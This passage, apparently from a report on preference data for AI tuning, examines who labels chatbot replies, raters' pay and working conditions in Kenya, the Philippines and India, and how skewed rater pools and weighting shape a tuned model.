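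Volunteers also choose how much to do and which tasks to take. A small number of them contributed a large share of the OpenAssistant data. Writing opening prompts was so popular that the organisers had to draw lots to decide which ones to continue, and about 52,000 of some 66,000 conversations contained only an opening prompt. The site rewarded people with points and public leaderboards. Writers earned extra points when other volunteers ranked their replies highly, which encouraged them to write what this community liked.

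Kilcher and colleagues posted a survey on the project's Discord chat server, and 270 people, about 2% of the volunteers, replied. Most were men, but they varied in education and knowledge of AI. People who follow a project's chat server are probably among its keenest members, so we can learn little from the survey about the thousands who contributed a few messages and left.

Ordinary users of a chatbot can supply labels by picking the better of two replies to a question they have just asked. Unlike hired raters, they don't have to guess what somebody else wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters may have misread the intentions of the customers who wrote the prompts. Labels from users can also cost almost nothing, since people are using the chatbot anyway. But Kirk and colleagues note that the public datasets with ratings from users, such as Chatbot Arena and WildChat, come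 from narrow communities and lean towards coding and similar tasks. A company that used its own customers would get more varied questions, but still no labels from residents who don't use its app.

### Panels of a dozen or fewer

Some projects recruit a handful of people in each country and rely on their knowledge of it. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) took this approach to test AI models on questions from six Asian countries. Each question combines a short text with a picture. For example, a user might ask "Should I gift this?" with a photograph of a clock. The question is not dangerous, but a clock is a taboo gift in Chinese-speaking settings because the phrase for giving one sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. Three raters scored each AI answer for safety and cultural appropriateness. These scores are not preference labels, but recruiting raters for either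 raises the same problems.

In India, outsourcing firms supplied 12 raters, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English. All eight Tamil and Hindi raters were Hindu, in a country with about 200 million Muslims. The Indian English group included two Muslims and a Catholic. The 15 raters in Singapore worked in Malay or Tamil, although ethnic Chinese make up about three quarters of the country's residents. The project relied on volunteers in Taiwan, Pakistan and Bangladesh.

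Korea had two panels of nine raters. An outsourcing firm recruited the panel that rated answers to English prompts, while Korean-speaking researchers on the project, eight of them graduate students, rated answers to Korean prompts. Parrish and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was above 0.9 for the English prompts and about 0.5 for the Korean ones. The Korean prompts may have raised subtler questions of politeness, or the researchers may have differed more among themselves than the hired raters did. We can't tell which from these figures because the panels differed in both language and raters.

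Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *GENDIS*, used even smaller panels of three nationals each in India, Kenya and Nigeria, recruited through professional networks. The raters labeled whether YouTube comments mentioned gender and, if so, how. All nine were current or former university students. They earned between about $4.40 a day in India and $14 a day in Kenya, while the lowest rate for Community Alignment was $28 an hour.

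A panel this size can work well for questions that most people in the country would answer the same way. Almost anyone raised with the taboo on clocks can report it. On contested values, however, the panel's majority can be the reverse of the country's. If 70% of a country prefers the spiritual reply to a grieving user and a developer picks three residents at random, there is about a 22% chance that at least two of them will prefer the secular reply. Real panels are not random, and three graduates from the same professional network are likely to share more than their nationality. Koch and colleagues say that their panels cannot fully represent the three countries.

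### Checking who is behind a label

Developers often learn a rater's country from the profile that the person filled in when joining a platform, which can be out of date. When Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM participants about birth and residence again in their own survey, they found that some had been born in, or lived in, countries the study had not recruited from, in some cases because Prolific's records were old or wrong. They kept these people in the dataset. Asking twice is an easy way to find honest errors, but a person who lied on the profile can repeat the lie.

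A language test doesn't show where a rater lives, since an Italian who moved to Toronto as a teenager would pass one in Italian. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues confirmed that raters outside India were native speakers of the language they worked in, and assigned each Indian rater to Hindi or English, whichever was stronger. Recruiters who deal with raters in person or keep detailed records can provide stronger evidence of residence. The rosters for Pluralis's Indian panels, for example, listed raters in cities such as Chennai, Lucknow and Mumbai. Keeping track of raters this closely is easy enough with 12 people but much harder with 3,603.

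Paying raters different rates by country gives them a reason to claim that they live somewhere with higher rates, so a developer that does this should not rely on their profiles alone. Checking identity only at sign-up also fails to catch account owners who later rent their accounts to somebody else. The profile still describes the owner accurately, so the sample can appear to match the census perfectly while the labels come from a stranger in another country. To rule this out, a developer would have to check identity again during the work.

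A rater may also let a chatbot judge for them. The main datasets all had some defence against this. Kirk and colleagues discouraged participants from submitting AI-written text. Wang and colleagues let raters check facts online but banned them from using language models. Kilcher and colleagues tried hard to stop volunteers copying text from elsewhere, but concede that some may have used automated methods to enter data.

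Zhang and colleagues describe the most elaborate checks. Every rater first completed ten training tasks, some of which contained a hidden test where only one reply was relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, the other replies might be a recipe, a joke and a message about booking a cruise. Anyone who failed two of these tests had to leave. Auditors also read samples of the raters' written explanations, and the project dropped people who repeatedly wrote poor ones, pasted in text or appeared to have used AI. In all, it removed more than 350 raters for failing several checks.

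These methods catch lazy raters more reliably than they catch raters who use chatbots. Any current model would pick out the science essay. Written explanations can reveal a chatbot, but in the main phase Zhang and colleagues asked for them on only 28% of comparisons. The rest recorded only a click, which doesn't show whether a person or a model chose the reply. If enough raters in a country let a chatbot choose, the reward model will learn the chatbot's preferences and the developer will mistake them for the country's.

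Screening for AI-written explanations can also remove honest raters. A Hindi speaker with limited English may choose a reply without help and then ask a chatbot to put the reason into English. An auditor who sees only the polished English cannot tell this from cheating. Removing such raters makes the pool even more educated and fluent in English. Letting raters explain themselves in their own language would give them less reason to use a chatbot and would open the work to people who know no English.

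## What do studies of paid raters in Kenya, the Philippines and India show?

Outsourcing firms and crowdwork platforms recruit many workers in Kenya, the Philippines and India, and journalists and researchers have documented what these workers earn and how managers treat them. Most of that evidence is about jobs other than preference comparison. Toxicity taggers mark texts as violent, hateful or sexual to train filters that detect such material. Content moderators decide which posts to remove from a social network. Image labellers outline pedestrians and road signs for self-driving cars. A rater who compares two chatbot replies may never see anything disturbing, and the question of which reply is better often has no correct answer.

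The same firms often sell several of these services, so a study of content moderators can reveal a lot about a rater's likely employer. But it is poor evidence of what raters earn for comparing replies or how the work feels to them.

### Kenya

The best-documented case is a set of contracts between OpenAI and Sama, a San Francisco firm with a large office in Nairobi. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four Sama employees. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages of text, some of them describing child abuse, murder or torture. About three dozen workers tagged the passages rather than choosing between replies, and OpenAI used the tags to train a detector that it built into ChatGPT.

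OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Junior workers, who made up most of the team, earned $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax, and the senior workers who checked their tags could earn up to $2. Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. Minimum wages normally apply before tax, so the real shortfall was probably smaller. Sama put take-home pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, declined to say which jobs earned the most, and said the $12.50 also covered benefits, infrastructure and supervisors.

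The two sides also disagree about the workload. Three employees told Perrigo they had to tag 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. A worker would have about two minutes per passage at 250 and nearly eight at 70, and some passages ran to well over 1,000 words. All four employees said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that therapists were available at any time.

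Figures for Kenyan data work in general are scarce. WageIndicator, a foundation that collects wage data, ran a survey with the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi group of data workers, and published early results in *Life After Meta* (2026). The 57 respondents averaged about 27 years old, and most had a bachelor's degree. In the month before the survey, women earned about 21,850 shillings (roughly $170) from their main employer or platform, and men about 26,100 (roughly $200). After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs.

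Far fewer earned enough to live on. WageIndicator calculates a "living tariff", which includes costs that self-employed people bear themselves, such as insurance and internet access. Two in ten men and no women earned that much. Women also averaged 20 hours of unpaid work a month.

The survey is a useful correction to the idea that Kenyan data workers usually earn less than the law requires, but its sample is tiny. If about half the respondents were men, two in ten men would be about six people. Participation was voluntary, and the survey went out during mass layoffs, which could explain why nine in ten respondents feared for their future. It also covered many kinds of data work without giving a separate rate for preference comparison.

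The Data Labelers Association gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, and had about 1,100 by June 2026. Its president, Joan Kinyua, told the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that people could work for a full month, receive nothing and have nobody to complain to. Debate about "platform workers" in Kenya had centred on drivers and couriers and left out data workers. The association has been working with Kenya's labour ministry and others to draft a code of conduct for employers. WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* quotes the association's vice-president as saying that CloudFactory, an outsourcing firm, was willing to offer longer contracts and better pay.

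It also wants an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements, as Koebler reported in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026). These agreements matter to the public as well as to workers, because a rater who may not discuss the job cannot tell fellow citizens what instructions a developer gave.

The lawsuits in Kenya mainly concern content moderation. Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Sama and Meta over working conditions in May 2022. In January 2023 Sama dismissed more than 180 moderators, and a group of them sued, arguing that the company was punishing them for organising. Meta answered that it had never employed them and that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company. The Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that Meta could be sued in Kenya. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta* records that the labour court postponed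 its next ruling in February 2026, before any trial had begun.

The dispute has since become political. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reported that Meta's contractor had taken its legal troubles to Kenya's president. According to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026), the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called in November 2026 for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms.

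Sama's more recent work for Meta was closer to chatbot training. Its workers labelled images and video from Meta's smart glasses, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. English News in Levels' *Meta Under Fire After Contract Ends* (2026), a short article for language learners and a weak source, adds that they checked whether AI answers to users' questions were adequate. In February 2026, Swedish newspapers reported that the footage included people undressing and using the toilet. Kenya's data protection office confirmed an investigation on March 31, according to HapaKenya (2026). Meta ended the contract, and in April Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people, most of whom worked on it, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. A developer that relied on one contractor for its Kenyan raters could lose them as quickly.

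Not everyone who does this work in Nairobi is Kenyan. *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025), by Fairwork, a research project that assesses working conditions, is about a Nigerian who worked there for Teleperformance, another outsourcing firm, and died in Kenya. It cites media reports that she had no work permit and that managers laughed when she asked for a ticket home. A developer should not record a worker as Kenyan just because the office is in Nairobi, although foreign residents may well belong in a Kenyan model's target population.

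### The Philippines

Filipinos have supplied preference labels, including some of OpenAI's early ones, but the best-known evidence on pay covers a mix of tasks on Remotasks, a platform owned by the data-labelling firm Scale AI.

The Washington Post's *Scale AI's Remotasks workers in the Philippines cry foul over low pay*, from August 2023, drew on interviews with 36 current and former freelancers. All but two said that Remotasks had delayed, reduced or cancelled their payments for finished tasks. Supervisors frequently posted notices of late or missing pay on an internal messaging platform that the reporters accessed. Scale AI said that late payments were "exceedingly rare". Workers often earned far less than the minimum wage, which was $6 to $10 a day depending on the region, but sometimes earned more.

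People who agree to talk to a newspaper are not a random sample, so 34 out of 36 is not a reliable estimate of how often Remotasks failed to pay. The internal messages are stronger evidence because supervisors wrote them for colleagues and workers and had no reason to exaggerate the problem.

Workers also told the Post that pay had collapsed. In a passage quoted by the newsletter The Tynan Files, they recalled earning as much as $200 a week at first. Around 2021, when Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela, rates on some projects fell from $10 a task to less than one cent. Screenshots of assignments supported this account. Tasks can take anywhere from a few seconds to an hour, so hourly pay may have fallen less. Still, the timing suggests that Filipinos were competing with lower-paid workers elsewhere.

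SOMO, a Dutch research group, cites a 2025 Equal Times investigation into Filipinos who labelled image data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale AI. The workers reported earning less than the legal minimum wage and having no health insurance or other social protection.

Some newer work pays far more. Outlier, another Scale AI subsidiary, advertised $30 to $50 an hour for specialists in biology, coding in Spanish, or Malay as spoken in Malaysia, according to AFP (2025). Workers don't always receive the advertised rate, but raters for a national model might also earn more because they face less competition. A Filipino who labels road signs competes with people in India and Venezuela, while few people outside the Philippines can judge whether a condolence message in Cebuano sounds natural. Pay gaps between countries also encourage the trade in rented accounts that AlgorithmWatch's *Scams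 and Shadow Workers* investigated.

### India

The Third Eye's *A Data Labeller Spots AI's Biases Against Their Community* cites figures from the industry body NASSCOM showing that about 70,000 people in India worked in data annotation by 2021. About 60% of revenue came from the United States, while only 10% of demand came from India. Experienced Indian annotators may therefore have spent most of their working time learning what American clients want.

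*Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) examines how firms organise annotation work. Between December 2020 and July 2021, the researchers interviewed 25 Indian annotators, ten people who managed annotation projects in several countries, and twelve practitioners, mostly engineers, who used the resulting data. All three researchers worked for Google, a large user of labelled data. Most of the annotators labelled images and video for self-driving cars, and many were salaried employees.

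All 25 had degrees in engineering or technology. A bachelor's degree was a standard entry requirement, and candidates often had to pass coding tests, though none of the 25 needed to write code in the job. NASSCOM found that over 80% of annotation employees came from rural, semi-rural or underserved backgrounds. The two findings are compatible, since people from these backgrounds can have engineering degrees. But a developer who hired its raters through these firms would get very few labels from people who left school at 16.

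Managers set daily targets and often raised them once most people could keep up. One woman's target rose from 30 images to 40, then 50, then 65. Annotators usually worked 8 to 10 hours a day, and sometimes 12, without extra pay for extra hours. When a checker rejected an image, the annotator had to redo it without credit towards the daily target. Projects typically had three layers of human checking, and the data was around 98% accurate when it went to the client. Some firms demanded no errors at all. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), an ethnography of two Indian annotation centres, similarly describes a pervasive preoccupation with counting.

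Karya, a nonprofit in Bengaluru, pays much better. In 2023 TIME visited two villages in Karnataka where people were reading sentences aloud in Kannada, their native language, to train speech software. Karya paid them at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, plus a 50% bonus for accurate recordings. It also promised them the proceeds whenever it resold their data. Its chief executive, Manu Chopra, recalled visiting a commercial centre in Mumbai where men labelled images for 30 rupees an hour (just under $0.40).

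Workers have not yet earned much despite the high hourly rate. Karya had paid nearly $800,000 to some 30,000 people, or about $27 each. On the project that TIME covered, the work ran out after about six hours. Karya caps each person's earnings at $1,500 to make room for others, and nobody had reached the cap. Grants covered the salaries of its 24 full-time employees, so Karya had not shown that a firm could pay these wages from sales alone.

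Karya's approach to recruitment may be more useful to the developer of a national model. When Karya opened its app to everyone, the first hundred people to sign up were all men from a dominant caste. It then asked local charities to hand out access codes according to income and diversity requirements. Workers needed a smartphone but no English. Reading aloud differs from judging a reply, but the charities could recruit raters in the same way, including many people whom an English screening test would exclude.

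### What do these conditions do to the labels?

A client that buys outlines of pedestrians reasonably wants every worker to draw them the same way. But when a firm requires the same uniformity in preference comparisons, the labels reflect the client's guideline more than the rater's own view, and managers record honest disagreement as error.

Wang and colleagues interviewed an annotator who had to label grass beside a road. The client rejected the work because it did not separate dry grass from gravel, although the original guideline had never asked for that. The annotator objected that the two were hard to tell apart in some images, and that the distinction made no difference where a fence kept the car away. Managers treated the objection as laziness. If raters get the same response when they say a reply to a widow sounds disrespectful, they will probably stop raising such objections.

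Raters have a reason to hide disagreement if they lose pay whenever a firm rejects their labels for differing from the majority. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer the spiritual reply to a grieving user and 30 prefer the secular one. Some of the 30 will start choosing the spiritual reply to get paid. If half of them switch, the recorded split becomes 85 to 15 and the reward gap doubles from about 0.85 to 1.73, so the model would learn a stronger consensus than the country has.

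Rushing would have the opposite effect, since raters who click at random to meet a target shrink the gap. A firm that sets high targets and punishes disagreement could distort its labels in both directions, and no one could tell from the final dataset by how much.

These effects follow from how reward models work, but none of the studies from the three countries measured them in preference labels. The evidence on other kinds of data is suggestive. Annotators told Wang and colleagues that firms skipped training when deadlines were tight, and that unclear instructions, poor images and bad tools made them miss their quality or quantity targets. One product manager said that an annotation company delivered much better work than a crowdwork platform, at a higher price. But the higher price also covers training and several rounds of checking, so the comparison does not show that paying workers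 more improves their labels.

Kalika Bali, a Microsoft researcher, told TIME that Karya's wages improved its data, which typically had an error rate below 1%. Bali sits unpaid on Karya's oversight board. Karya also differs from its rivals in its tasks, its recruitment and its bonus for accuracy, so higher pay may well help, but comparing them cannot isolate its effect. Early on, paying by the task encouraged Anthropic's raters to have quicker conversations, which is better evidence that the form of payment matters.

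A developer could test this cheaply by randomly assigning raters from one country to different pay rates and deadlines and giving them all the same pairs of replies. Agreement with the majority would be a misleading measure of quality because pressure to conform increases agreement. The developer could measure quality better by showing each rater a few pairs twice, some days apart, and counting how often their answers change.

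### Did African raters teach chatbots to say "delve"?

ChatGPT became known for overusing certain words, especially "delve". One popular explanation is that the word is common in African business English, and that low-paid raters in countries such as Kenya and Nigeria rewarded replies that sounded right to them. If so, raters in one part of the world have changed how the model writes for everyone else.

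Preference tuning could do this even if raters liked the word only slightly. Suppose two replies are identical except for "delve", and raters choose the one containing it 55% of the time. If the starting model is equally likely to give either reply, tuning with a weak penalty for drifting from that model (β of 0.1) shifts the odds to about 7 to 1 in favour of "delve".

There is good evidence that human judgements contribute to language models' overuse of certain words. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) collected 32 words and expressions that earlier research had found to be overused, and showed experimentally that human evaluators favoured them. This supports the link between overuse and preference tuning, but does not show whether the evaluators' backgrounds or the task itself produced the preference.

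*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) describes an earlier experiment with 201 people recruited in India. Participants chose between two abstracts that ChatGPT had written for the same scientific paper, one with at least three of the suspect words and one with none. The results suggested that people may react differently to "delve" than to the other words, which makes a single explanation for the whole list less likely. The experiment cannot settle a claim about African English, because nobody was recruited from Africa.

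*Word Overuse and Alignment* notes that follow-up research has not substantiated the dialect explanation and that the preference for formal words may come from the task. A hurried rater in Nairobi or Ohio might take a formal word as a sign of careful writing.

The known facts about OpenAI's raters also give the hypothesis little support. The Kenyans at Sama tagged toxic passages, which is unlikely to have taught a model to prefer "delve" to "look into". Among the 19 contractors who described themselves for Ouyang and colleagues, Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups. OpenAI may have used many African raters later, but it has published too little for outsiders to check. In a fair test, people in Nigeria, Kenya, India and the United States would judge the same pairs of responses, with the same instructions and pay. If only the Nigerians and Kenyans favoured "delve", dialect would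 be the likely cause.

### The case for outsourcing

For many workers, the alternative to this work is a worse job or none. When Sama cancelled its contracts with OpenAI, it told staff that it wanted to protect them from disturbing material. Staff replied that the work was "a way to provide for our families", one employee told Perrigo. Most moved to projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. In Karnataka, a student who earned about $4 for a day's labour in the fields could earn more than that in an hour with Karya.

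Sama's late founder argued in 2018 that higher wages could disrupt local economies and do more harm than good. Many data workers have told TIME's reporter that this is a convenient theory for companies that profit from their labour. Karya's experience can't settle the argument, because $27 per person is too little to disrupt a local economy.

Working for an annotation firm also has advantages over freelancing, including a fixed salary, insurance and a pension. Many of the Indians Wang and colleagues interviewed were proud of contributing to AI. But the work builds fewer skills than job advertisements imply. Annotators often rose to checking other people's work within about six months, but only two of the 25 got beyond senior checker. One moved into data science, thanks to online courses. In Kenya, Edwin Mwaura told WageIndicator that employers in other fields saw no value in his eight years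 of data labelling.

The main attraction for a developer is lower cost. A developer with $100,000 can buy 8,000 hours of work at the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama, but about 3,600 at $28, the lowest rate in Meta's Community Alignment project. The difference matters on contested questions, where a developer may need dozens or hundreds of raters for a single prompt.

Low wages account for only a small part of that saving. Raising a worker's pay from $1.50 to $4.50 an hour would increase the hourly price from $12.50 to $15.50, ignoring payroll taxes, and the same budget would still buy about 6,450 hours. To make sure the money reached the raters, the developer would have to write their take-home pay into the contract. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had left decisions about pay to Sama.

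## How much does the mix of raters within a country matter?

A balanced rater pool costs more than a convenient one, so a developer on a budget needs to know how far wrong the convenient pool would be. Suppose 60% of a country's people live in cities and 40% in the countryside, but 90% of the raters are urban because the outsourcing firm has its offices in a city. For one prompt, 60% of urban people prefer reply A to reply B, and only 20% of rural people do. If the raters are typical of their groups, support for A is

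among raters: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%

in the country: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%

The pool prefers reply A, but the country prefers B. The reward gap is 0.24 in favour of A when it should be 0.24 in favour of B. Tuning can magnify this error. With a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model (β of 0.1), a model that began at even odds would give A about 11 times as often as B, whereas tuning on the country's own preferences would have made it give B about 11 times as often as A.

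The 12-point error is the product of two gaps. The share of urban people in the pool is 30 points too high, and urban people are 40 points more likely than rural people to prefer A. If either gap were zero, there would be no error. For example, the shortage of older Indian raters in Meta's Community Alignment project does harm only to the extent that younger and older Indians judge the same replies differently.

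### How far apart are the groups?

Age may matter more than politics or ethnicity. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, where all three work. Each person chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models and said which was better. After weighting the results to census figures, the researchers ranked 28 models overall and within each group. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

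Ranks can make small differences look large. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight difference in raters' tastes could move a model several places. The study also left out gender, education and income. It provides little evidence about contested values, because over 70% of the conversations were requests for information. People called a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety.

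*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) dealt with gender, a subject on which people were more likely to disagree. The researchers paid 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. Many of the replies were offensive by design. They came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy and sometimes as an empathetic person. Each participant rated five replies on five qualities (toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness), which gave 27,375 ratings.

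Men rated the replies as less toxic than women did (18%). Conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did (27%), as did Black participants compared with White participants (44%). The paper reports these figures as changes in odds, and the differences in probability are smaller. If a woman has an even chance of rating a reply above some point on the toxicity scale, a comparable man has a chance of about 45%. In a country that is half female, an all-male pool would be off by only two or three percentage points. These are averages over many replies, however, and the gap on a single prompt could be much wider.

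Country made no significant difference to ratings of any of the five qualities once the researchers had accounted for age, gender, politics and ethnicity, although the difference for helpfulness was fairly close to significant. On this subject, differences within the two countries were easier to detect than differences between them. But both countries are rich and Western, the German participants read machine translations of English text, and a study of this size could miss a small gap between countries.

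People in the same group also disagreed with one another. When Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each group, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44, far below the 1 of perfect agreement. PRISM, the dataset from Kirk and colleagues, allows a sharper comparison because different participants sometimes rated the same reply to the same prompt. Their scores differed by about 35 points on a 100-point scale. When one participant received the same reply from two models, the two scores differed by about 6 points. Each comparison rests on only about 40 cases, and a person who sees identical replies side by side will naturally score them alike. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the disagreement is a real difference in taste. Because one rural rater is a poor guide to what rural people think, a developer needs many raters from each group.

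Not every study finds group differences. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had 550 raters choose the better of two actions in a range of scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. Their inclination to choose actions showing a particular trait was consistent across demographic groups. That measure averages over scenarios, so two groups could make opposite choices in particular scenarios and still look the same. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that every skewed pool produces skewed labels.

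### When a few people choose for everyone

Kirk and colleagues wanted to know how one group's feedback affects people who gave none. They used the 21 existing models in PRISM to approximate tuning a model on each group's labels and asking everyone else to rate it. They drew a panel of participants at random, found the model its members had rated highest on average, and assumed everyone would have to use it. They then checked how a wider population had rated that model. They repeated the draw many times to see how well each kind of panel tended to choose.

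The researchers drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from PRISM's representative US sample. They also drew panels of 100 made up only of men, only of white people or only of people aged 45 and over. They measured the results for the whole US sample and separately for people who were not male, people who were not white and people under 45.

Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. Panels of 100 men also did worse for the population than representative panels of 100. Panels drawn from one group tended to leave people outside it worse off.

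The panels of 100 white people served the US sample as a whole better than representative panels of the same size did, but they left non-white people worse off. This may be because white people were the majority, so an all-white panel gave a less noisy measure of the majority's taste. The majority's gain could then have outweighed the minority's loss in the average. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would conclude that leaving out non-white raters had improved the model. To notice the harm, the developer would have to measure each group's satisfaction separately.

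Participants saw up to four models' replies to their opening prompt, and in the US sample no model was the favourite more than 45% of the times it appeared. That is well above the 25% that chance would give with four replies, but even the most popular model would win less often against all 20 rivals at once. A perfectly balanced pool of raters therefore cannot produce a single model that is everyone's favourite, although people who prefer another model don't necessarily dislike it, since it may be their second choice.

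The results were similar when the researchers repeated the analysis with the British sample, but the experiment has limits. Choosing among 21 finished models is much cruder than tuning one, and the samples were too small to be representative on traits that nobody measured. The groups also talked about different things. Older participants, for example, asked more about elections and travel, so a panel of older people may have chosen a model that was good at those subjects. Kirk and colleagues could not separate this from a difference in taste. A developer would want to know which it was, because collecting prompts from more kinds of people would address a difference in subjects, but a difference in taste would require more kinds of people to judge the replies.

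### Models tuned on one group's labels

Ali and colleagues came closer to the ideal experiment by tuning models. They took equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups and used direct preference optimization to tune one copy of a model on each set. They did this with seven open models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters and pooled the results. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the tuned models' replies.

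| Ratings from | Compared with ratings from | Quality scored | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Toxicity | 3.5 points lower |
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness | 4.9 points higher |
| White participants | Black participants | Emotional awareness | 4.6 points higher |

The differences are in the expected direction. Men had called fewer replies toxic, so training on their ratings discouraged toxic replies less. The effects did not extend to every measure; for instance, using women's toxicity ratings instead of men's made no significant difference to emotional awareness.

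A gap of 3 to 5 points is modest, given that the researchers replaced one group entirely with another. A more ordinary skew, such as a pool that is 70% male, would probably have a smaller effect. But the prompts were all about gender, so the study does not show how large the gap would be for prompts about religion or land.

The table also shouldn't be read as a ranking of raters, because GPT-4o-mini's scores reflect its own standard of emotional awareness, which may be closer to the White participants' than to the Black participants'. A model tuned on Black participants' ratings could suit Black users better and still score lower. Two experts checked 50 of the scores, with 85% agreement, but this doesn't settle whose standard is right. The researchers would have had to show the finished models to new people from each group to learn which model suits which group.

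### Correcting a skewed pool with weights

A developer who cannot recruit more rural raters can make each one count for more. The weight for a group is its share of the population divided by its share of the pool. In the example at the start of this section, that gives

urban: 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67

rural: 0.4 / 0.1 = 4

Suppose the pool has 1,000 raters, 900 urban and 100 rural. Reply A gets 540 urban votes and 20 rural ones. After weighting, these become 360 and 80, for a total of 440 out of 1,000, which matches the country's true figure of 44%. In training, the developer multiplies each label's contribution to the adjustment by the rater's weight. It also makes sense to divide that contribution by the number of labels the rater supplied, because otherwise someone who labels ten times as much has ten times the influence.

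Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because 40% of the result now depends on 100 people. Survey researchers express the loss as an effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision. The usual formula, set out in Q Research Software's *Kish's Effective Sample Size Formula*, is

effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

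The weights add up to 1,000. Their squares add up to 900 × 0.67² + 100 × 4², or 400 + 1,600 = 2,000. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000,000 / 2,000 = 500, so the developer has paid for 1,000 raters but got the precision of 500. The margin of error around 44% is about 4.4 points, compared with 3.1 for 1,000 equally weighted raters.

Developers can limit the loss of precision by capping the weights, but this brings back part of the error that weighting corrected. If no rater may count for more than 2, the effective size rises to 800, but rural people then make up only a quarter of the weighted pool and estimated support for A is exactly 50%. Weighting also cannot help if the pool contains no rural raters.

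Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested whether rebalancing the raters changes a tuned model. They took the preferences of 1,394 PRISM participants from many countries and tried two ways of making the group resemble American adults. The first was sortition, the selection of people by lot that citizens' assemblies use. A lottery drew a panel of 145, the largest that could meet the quotas, to roughly match the United States on seven traits, including religion, education and age. The researchers designed the lottery to maximize the lowest chance of selection for any participant, so that it would not exclude uncommon kinds of people. The second method kept everyone's labels and weighted them by each participant's chance of being drawn.

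They tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on these sets of labels and asked each version 3,000 questions. GPT-5.2 ranked the answers by how well they fitted 75 principles from the public process that Huang and colleagues ran with American adults. The model tuned on the panel's labels beat the one tuned on the whole unweighted pool 62% of the time, while the model tuned on weighted labels beat that same baseline only 52% of the time.

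The evidence that a developer should throw away nine tenths of the labels and keep a balanced panel is thin. Sana and colleagues prove that, averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw, training on a panel pursues the same objective as weighting, so something other than demographic balance must explain the panel's much larger lead. The lead may have come from the particular 145 people, since the researchers drew only one panel and did not compare it with 145 participants chosen at random. Only 56 of the 145 took part as US participants. Training repeatedly on a small set of labels might also have helped, although the panel's model still came first after a shorter run that changed it no more than the others. Until someone repeats the test with many panels and human judges, the 52% is probably the better guide to what rebalancing an existing pool can achieve.

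### When the people reached are unusual

Weighting assumes that the rural raters in the pool think like the rural people outside it, but they may not. Rural people who label data online need a good connection, may need English, and may have studied or worked in a city, so their tastes could be closer to those of urban people.

The chapter *Non-Response and Weighting* gives a formula for the resulting error. Each person has some probability p of ending up in the sample. If y is 1 for a person who prefers A and 0 for anyone else, then

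expected average in the sample = population average + covariance of y and p / average p

The covariance measures whether people who prefer A are also more likely to take part. If everyone has the same chance, it is zero and the sample is right on average. Suppose that 20% of rural people prefer A and have a 4% chance of joining the pool, while the other 80% prefer B and have a 1% chance. The average chance is 1.6% and the covariance is 0.0048, so the error is 0.0048 / 0.016, or 30 percentage points. Half of the rural raters prefer A, compared with 20% of rural people.

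Without weights, the pool would now put support for A at 59%. With them, the figure is

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 50% = 56%

which is still 12 points too high and still on the wrong side of one half. The developer has given up half of the effective sample for a three-point improvement, and each unusual rural rater now counts as four people. Hiring more raters through the same channel would not help either, since the number of raters does not appear in the formula.

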